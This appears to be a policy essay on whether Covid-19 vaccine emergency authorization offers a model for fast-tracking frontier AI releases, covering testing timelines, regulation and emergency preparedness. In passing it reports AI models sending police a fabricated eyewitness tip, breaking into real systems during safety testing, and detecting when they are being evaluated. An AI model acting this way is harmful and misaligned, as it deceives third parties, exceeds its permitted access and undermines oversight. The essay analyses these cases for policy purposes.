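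A government's decision not to create a test is easy to overlook because, unlike a waived vaccine trial, it leaves no visible gap. There is no file to open later, no condition to enforce and no date on which normal rules return.

### Why none of these cases equals a pandemic or a major war

Covid-19 was killing people every day while the FDA waited for trial results, and economists could estimate the cost of each day of delay. The AI dangers that worried officials in 2026 had mostly not happened yet. Trump delayed the order on Mythos for 12 days with no visible harm, and officials then took another two months to design the framework. In a real emergency, each week of delay would have caused harm that newspapers could report.

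Hegseth had adopted the wartime approach because of competition with rivals, not battlefield losses, and the war with Iran lasted 38 days and did not threaten the United States with defeat. A government that feared losing a major war might accept far greater risks from an untested model than the Pentagon did in 2026. It might also become more careful if an AI failure had just caused it to lose a battle.

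Public demand also differed. In 2020 no vaccine was available and hundreds of millions of people were waiting for one, though many were wary of a rushed one. In 2026 most people could already use capable AI models, so few were pressing for the early release of a new one. That could change if criminals or a hostile state were using AI to shut down hospitals and banks, and an unreleased American model offered the best way to find and repair the weaknesses. Officials would then want to use the model even as they feared its dangers, and a voluntary test of up to 30 days would be easy to cut.

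## Whether the vaccine precedent carries over to AI

A government that is thinking of shortening a safety review has to weigh the good that earlier use would do against the extra harm that a shorter review might let through. As a rule of thumb, shortening is worthwhile if:

benefit per month × months gained > added probability of serious harm × size of that harm

Officials could make a reasonable estimate of each quantity for the Covid-19 vaccines, but they would have to guess at most of them for a frontier model.

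### The rule with round numbers

Suppose a vaccine would save 20,000 lives a month, and regulators approve it four months sooner by accepting two months of follow-up instead of six. The shorter review saves 80,000 lives, slightly less than the estimates for a four-month delay in the United States. Suppose also that it raises the chance of missing a delayed side effect by 10 percentage points, and that 100 million people receive the vaccine before doctors notice the side effect. The side effect would have to kill 800,000 people, or one in every 125 recipients, to cancel the benefit. At that rate it would kill about 160 of the 20,000 vaccinated volunteers in a large trial. Researchers would see it unless it took more than two months to appear, and harms from vaccines generally begin within six weeks.

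Now suppose that hackers are attacking hospitals and banks, and that an unreleased AI model can find and repair the weaknesses they exploit. Releasing the model would prevent $5 billion of damage a month, so cutting its review from three months to one would prevent $10 billion. But thieves could copy the model and use it for attacks, or it could do something destructive that its developer did not intend. The table shows how much the shorter review could raise the probability of such a disaster and still be worthwhile.

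| Size of the disaster | Highest acceptable added probability |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 1% |
| $10 trillion | 0.1% |

Nobody knows which row would apply to a real model, or whether the true probability would exceed the limit. Even the benefit is uncertain, because it depends on how much better the new model is than the ones defenders already have.

The added probability is especially hard to estimate because it is the product of three others: the chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, the chance that the skipped tests would have found it, and the chance that officials would then have held the model back. If these are 10%, 20% and 50%, the added probability is 1%. If the tests are so poor that they would have found almost nothing, skipping them adds almost no risk, so the rule favours a shorter review even for a very dangerous model. But the rule only compares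 a short review with a long one, and a model that no available test can show to be safe may be too dangerous to release after either.

### A product that keeps changing

One dose of a vaccine is much like the next, so researchers can pool data from millions of recipients. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's drug regulation, argues in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that drug regulators depend heavily on this sameness. He doubts that it holds for AI.

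A customer can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data, or by connecting it to software that gives it new tools. A regulator would have to decide which of these versions count as new products. Inspectors will miss dangerous versions if the definition of a new product is so broad that they have too many to examine, or so narrow that it leaves those versions out.

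Developers also replace the original models quickly. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A review of a model lasting several months could end after the developer has released a newer one.

The FDA's retraining plan for CLEWICU, the intensive-care warning software, shows that regulators can handle some change in a narrow product. But a frontier model might write a letter and then search a power company's software for flaws, and a good result on the first task is little evidence of how it will do on the second.

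### Harms that spread

Vaccine side effects mostly harm the people vaccinated, and they occur individually. Doctors can count the cases, and officials can halt the vaccine's use, as they did after six cases of clotting with the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Many AI harms are similar. Bad medical advice from a chatbot, for example, harms the people who follow it, and researchers could in principle estimate how often this happens.

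Other AI harms could spread well beyond the user. A single person who made a biological weapon with a model's help might injure millions of people who had never used the model. The first sign of such harm could be the whole disaster, with no small cluster of early cases for officials to act on. Vaccines can also harm people who never received them. In 1955, children given live virus in Cutter's polio vaccine infected others, but doctors had individual cases to trace.

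*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) adds that a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, and few people would want to steal it, but thieves might well want an unreleased model that is good at hacking. This raises the question of whether a government should require approval for large training runs as well as releases. Requiring approval in one country would also give limited protection if developers could do the same work somewhere with weaker rules.

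Consent to AI is also different. In 2020 people could weigh what was known about a vaccine and refuse it. Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI told Axios that most people meet AI through banks, news organizations and other companies that use it. They may therefore not know that a new model is involved.

### Tests with no agreed endpoint

Covid-19 vaccine trials counted the people who fell ill, and the FDA had published the standard it wanted the results to meet. AI developers have no comparable measure of whether a model is safe. They can measure how many hacking puzzles a model solves, but not how many attacks will follow its release.

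Some tests have also become too easy. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Amin Karbasi of Cisco describes "a crisis in benchmarking" because many models now score highly on standard cyber tests. Models also often detect that they are being tested, so their test results may not predict how they behave in use.

The rule of three, which puts an upper bound on how common an unseen vaccine side effect can be, is also less helpful for AI. If a model behaves well in 3,000 tests, the rule applies only to situations like those tested. Real users will bring other situations, and attackers will look for a request that makes the model misbehave, even if only one in a million does.

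Carpenter compares AI tests with the stress tests that regulators use to check whether a bank could survive a crisis. Stress tests do not need thousands of identical cases, so they avoid some of the problems of a drug trial. But testers can only include dangers they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell cite the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

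### How much time testers get

Outside testing of frontier models is already short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did much of the research and the publisher only spot-checked it, but the list includes quotations from the original documents. Many developers disclose no testing period, so the disclosed periods may not be typical.

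| Model | Outside tester | Disclosed testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR is a non-profit evaluator, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. A third group, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks, and every period in the table is shorter than that.

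Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers who are short of time cannot design tests for the particular model, fix faulty tests or repeat surprising results. They may therefore miss a dangerous ability or report one that does not exist. More time would have limited value if testers could only send the model questions and read its answers. Charnock and colleagues would like some testers to see the model's internal workings and the developer's own results, with controls to prevent leaks.

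Several evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that their time to test models was shrinking, in some cases from weeks to days. They often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* finds that outside access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. Developers also run their own tests, but *STREAM (ChemBio) (2025)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that some safety teams have had only hours or days to consider the results before release.

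Executive Order 14409 may give government testers longer, up to 30 days, but participation is voluntary. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Britain's institute did not get one new model for pre-release testing in September 2026, though it had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These short periods weaken the case for an emergency exemption, because only a very severe crisis would justify cutting them. Cutting a vaccine's follow-up from six months to two saves four months, whereas cutting an AI test from 30 days to 10 saves only 20 days. In the cyberattack example, those 20 days are worth about $3.3 billion, so raising the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by just 0.33 percentage points would cancel the benefit.

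### Late discoveries

A government can accept a shorter review more safely if it will quickly notice when something goes wrong. A recent AI incident gives reason to doubt that it would. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the model was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police did not know about it before then because the notification had gone to spam.

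This was a minor incident, but it shows why AI needs more than a system for reporting harms. People with chest pain after a vaccination know that something is wrong, and they or their doctors can report it. The police had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written the tip, so only the company could easily have found out.

Research published after release also tends to come slowly. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts? (2025)* found that developers sometimes published further results six to eighteen months after a model came out, though it had few such cases. OpenAI's first fairness results for GPT-3.5 came a year and a half after the model's release. At the pace of releases in 2026, a delay that long would cover several generations of models.

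Some AI harm happens before release. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and an internal research model had also gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Vaccine trials also expose people before approval, but only people who have agreed to take part.

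### Whether a release can be undone

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone at once, whereas doctors can stop giving a vaccine but cannot remove it from people who have already received it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models in 2026 after the government imposed an export control. The company later restored its Fable model with new safeguards.

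A hosted model is easier to withdraw than a vaccine because its developer can switch it off, and this makes early release less risky. But switching it off does not retrieve stolen data or dangerous instructions that a user has already copied, and it can hurt hospitals and businesses that depend on the model.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and keep a copy, and no authority can then recall the model. An emergency rule that makes sense for a hosted model might therefore be reckless for a downloadable one, even if the two perform identically in tests.

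### The case for drug-style approval

Carpenter defines "approval regulation" as mandatory testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses a company's test results to decide whether it may sell its product. Many proposals called "an FDA for AI" include only one of the two. For example, a company might have to publish test results that the government can't use to block a sale, or get a licence that requires only a fee and a form and so produces no evidence about the product.

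A regulator that must approve products changes what companies do long before it makes a decision. It usually wants stronger evidence than a company would collect by itself, so the company tests more. A drug company also expects to bring its next product to the same regulator, which gives it a reason to behave well even when nobody is checking a particular trial. This incentive could be strong in AI, because frontier developers release models far more often than drug companies launch medicines.

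Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless conclude that the conditions for such a system may not yet exist. The FDA usually knows when a drug trial is taking place, because companies must register the drug and hospitals help run the trial, but AI developers can do most of their testing in private. They also note that government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while AI has nothing similar.

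A regulator might detect the largest training runs by the computing power they use. Smaller developers would be harder to find, especially if they could cheaply turn an existing model into a dangerous one. An approval requirement would therefore be easier to enforce if a few large companies dominated the industry.

The deepest problem is uncertainty about the risks. Toxicologists have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so the FDA knows what to look for and roughly how likely it is. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which people can list the possible events but not their probabilities. AI may be worse, because nobody has thought of some of the possible events. Carpenter suggests that regulators will need to spend as much effort imagining what could go wrong as calculating how likely it is. But Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the strictest possible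 rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. Officials should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

These problems may not be permanent. The 1906 federal drug law gave the government power over most medicines only after they reached the market. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and in 1962 the government began requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. Carpenter and Ezell think that lighter AI rules, such as registration and incident reporting, could provide the knowledge needed for a stricter system later. But they admit that the first severe disaster might leave no chance to learn from it.

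*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposes introducing oversight in stages. Companies would first share their own test results, independent bodies would later run tests during and after training, and regulators could eventually block the release of a high-risk model.

### The case against it

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Kevin Hassett's remark about drug-style approval, argues that regulators are too cautious because the public blames them for a bad drug but not for a good one that arrives late. Its main example is the heart drug propranolol. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays in approving this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

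The pandemic supports part of this argument. A four-month wait for the vaccines would probably have killed tens of thousands of Americans, and the FDA's rules slowed virus testing in February 2020. But delaying an AI model usually does less harm than delaying a medicine, because people can keep using the previous model, while a patient whose only effective drug is awaiting approval has no alternative. The argument is strongest in a crisis where the new model can do something important that no existing one can.

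The essay also compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. Research and trials take up far more of those years than the regulator's decision does, so an approval system for AI could take much less time. Still, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, the tests that a regulator demands are usually the most expensive part of approval. A demanding AI regulator could cause long delays even if it made its decisions in a week.

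Requiring approval would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive delays better than start-ups can. A rule covering only the most capable models would spare most small developers, but not one about to catch up with the leaders. The essay also argues that requiring approval for software that produces speech may violate the First Amendment. That objection seems stronger against a rule about what a model may output than against a test of whether it can hack into a bank.

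The essay argues for voluntary testing, but a developer can refuse it or stop inviting testers it dislikes. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". That may make an evaluator hesitate to ask for more time or publish a harsh report.

Some critics of FDA-style approval for AI think the current American system is worse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed but points out that it would at least involve technical grounds, published reasons and a chance to appeal. When the government restricted Anthropic's models, the company had to negotiate in private, and the public learned what the dispute was about from the press. The Center for American Progress, on the left, wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts whenever officials restrict a model. The two groups disagree about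 how much regulation there should be, but both want the government to explain its decisions and defend them in court.

### Calls for a Warp Speed programme for AI

Some people want to copy the funding side of the vaccine programme. In the Washington Examiner article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye calls for a programme to build an AI system that automates AI research so well that ten years of progress takes one. Laye wants the government to define that goal, set tests for it, coordinate computing power, protect the work from spies and fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups. Laye is certain that the goal is achievable within a year with the right coordination, but does not estimate how much time the programme would save or what it would cost.

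The proposal is ambitious and involves many agencies and companies, which fits some of the conditions that D'Souza and colleagues set for reusing the Warp Speed model. It fits poorly with their condition that the market will not solve the problem, since private companies already lead AI research and pay for it themselves. They spend heavily on models before knowing how well the models will work or sell. Unlike the money for vaccine factories in 2020, a subsidy might mostly pay for work the companies were going to do anyway.

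Laye's case for government help with security is better. The article draws on a workshop by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, where forecasters and policy experts thought private developers were poorly protected against foreign spies. A company has less reason to pay for strong protection if much of the damage from a theft would fall on other people. Government agencies also know more about foreign spies than a company can easily learn.

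Laye's plan has no independent regulator like the FDA. The government would set the targets and the tests for a programme it wanted to succeed, and nobody would have the power to reject the result. Faster AI research would also leave less time to examine each new model.

### Public money for safety research

A Warp Speed programme for AI safety would pass the market test more easily, because companies have reason to spend too little on better safety tests. A company that pays for one gets only part of the benefit, since its competitors and the public gain as well.

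Some of the gaps are cheap to fill. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, told Axios that a realistic hacking test would need unpublished software flaws. These cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and hostile governments compete to buy them. A test with 50 such flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, which is at most 0.1% of the sum in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Genesis Mission gives researchers data, computing power and grants for using AI in science. None of the scientific challenges in the announcement concerns the safety of frontier models.

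A crash programme needs a goal with a clear test of success, and "make AI safe" is too vague to provide one. Narrower goals would work better. A government could buy computing time for outside testers, build test environments that a model cannot escape, or offer a prize for finding flaws that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. The prize would work like an advance purchase of vaccines, since the government would pay only for a method that worked. None of this requires a lower standard. If testing began while a model was still in training, officials would have more of the evidence before a crisis forced them to decide.

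### Preparing before the crisis

A government that waits for an emergency before designing its rules will probably design them badly. In the first months of the pandemic, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared it with a gradual arrival of advanced AI in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. In this "slow takeoff", the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Governments would have time to learn from weaker systems, act on warnings and agree that there was a problem.

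Krakovna argues that governments had similar chances with Covid-19 and mostly wasted them. Countries had dealt with SARS but did not adapt what they had learned to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China, yet most did not stock up on protective equipment. In March 2020, many people still dismissed the disease as no worse than flu. Krakovna later added that governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant, which suggests that they can improve with practice.

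The vaccines are a partial exception, since scientists applied their research on SARS and MERS to the new virus. The comparison is also imperfect because AI could develop gradually, giving governments years to act, whereas they had weeks with Covid-19. But a slow danger may never create the sense of crisis that finally made them act in 2020.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the United States prepare for three kinds of emergency: a model that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model, and the discovery of a way around the safeguards that stop a public model from helping to make biological weapons. It calls for a dedicated response unit, a hotline staffed by experts, inspectors inside AI companies, regular drills and a clear division of duties between agencies. Officials would also decide in advance which events would trigger each plan.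 *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) makes a related proposal that Chinese regulators require developers to adopt if-then safety commitments.

Mengesha and colleagues warn against planning too closely for one scenario. A flu pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting plans did not suit Covid-19. In a small pilot, the team judged whether governments could use 13 powers and skills in a range of AI crises, and concluded that most would not be ready in time without preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13, so a single gap could ruin the response. These results are tentative because the team rated only a fifth of the powers and skills on its list, and at most two people assessed each one.

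### What an emergency authorization for AI would need

American developers need no permission to release a frontier model, so an emergency authorization would give them little. For it to matter, Congress would first have to require approval for certain models or uses, such as running hospital networks or power stations. The government could instead attach an authorization's conditions to its own AI purchases, but this would cover far fewer cases.

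Before an emergency, officials should publish the evidence they will want to see, so that they have a threshold to defend, as the FDA had for vaccines but not for plasma. One threshold could not cover every use of a frontier model, but officials could set one for a narrow use. For a model that repairs hospital software, they might require it to fix a set share of known flaws in systems it had never seen, without shutting down any of those systems. They should also check whether an adequate alternative exists, such as a model already on sale. Section 564 requires a similar check for medical products.

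The authorization should cover one version of the model, a stated task and a list of approved users. This would partly solve Carpenter's problem of defining the product. The developer would keep the model on its own computers and not publish the weights. OpenAI did something similar when it released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for the first two weeks. The government has not published how it chooses the organizations that get such access, but an emergency law could require it to do so.

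An expiry date matters more for AI than for a vaccine because AI products and their competitors change so quickly. An authorization might last 60 days and end automatically unless the developer supplied new evidence. This would also help enforce the duty to keep testing. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of 85 required follow-up studies. Companies would have a much stronger reason to finish such studies if they would otherwise lose their authorization.

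Independent advisers should see the evidence before the decision. The FDA could hold its vaccine meetings in public, but a public discussion of a model's hacking abilities might help criminals. A committee with security clearance could examine the secret material, publish its vote with a general explanation, and release the details once they are no longer dangerous. Its members should not work for the developer or for the agency that wants to use the model.

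Users would have to report incidents, as health workers did with the vaccines, but the false police tip shows that this would not be enough. The developer should also search the model's records every few days, and someone from outside should check that it does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI (2026)* notes that most outside evaluations have not given testers access to a developer's live internal systems. An inspector inside the company would have that access and could also check unreleased models for problems.

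Finally, an agency needs clear legal power to withdraw the authorization and a practical way to do it. Losing the model suddenly could leave a hospital less safe than before, so each user should have a backup. The agency and the developer should rehearse and time a shutdown before the first approved user connects.
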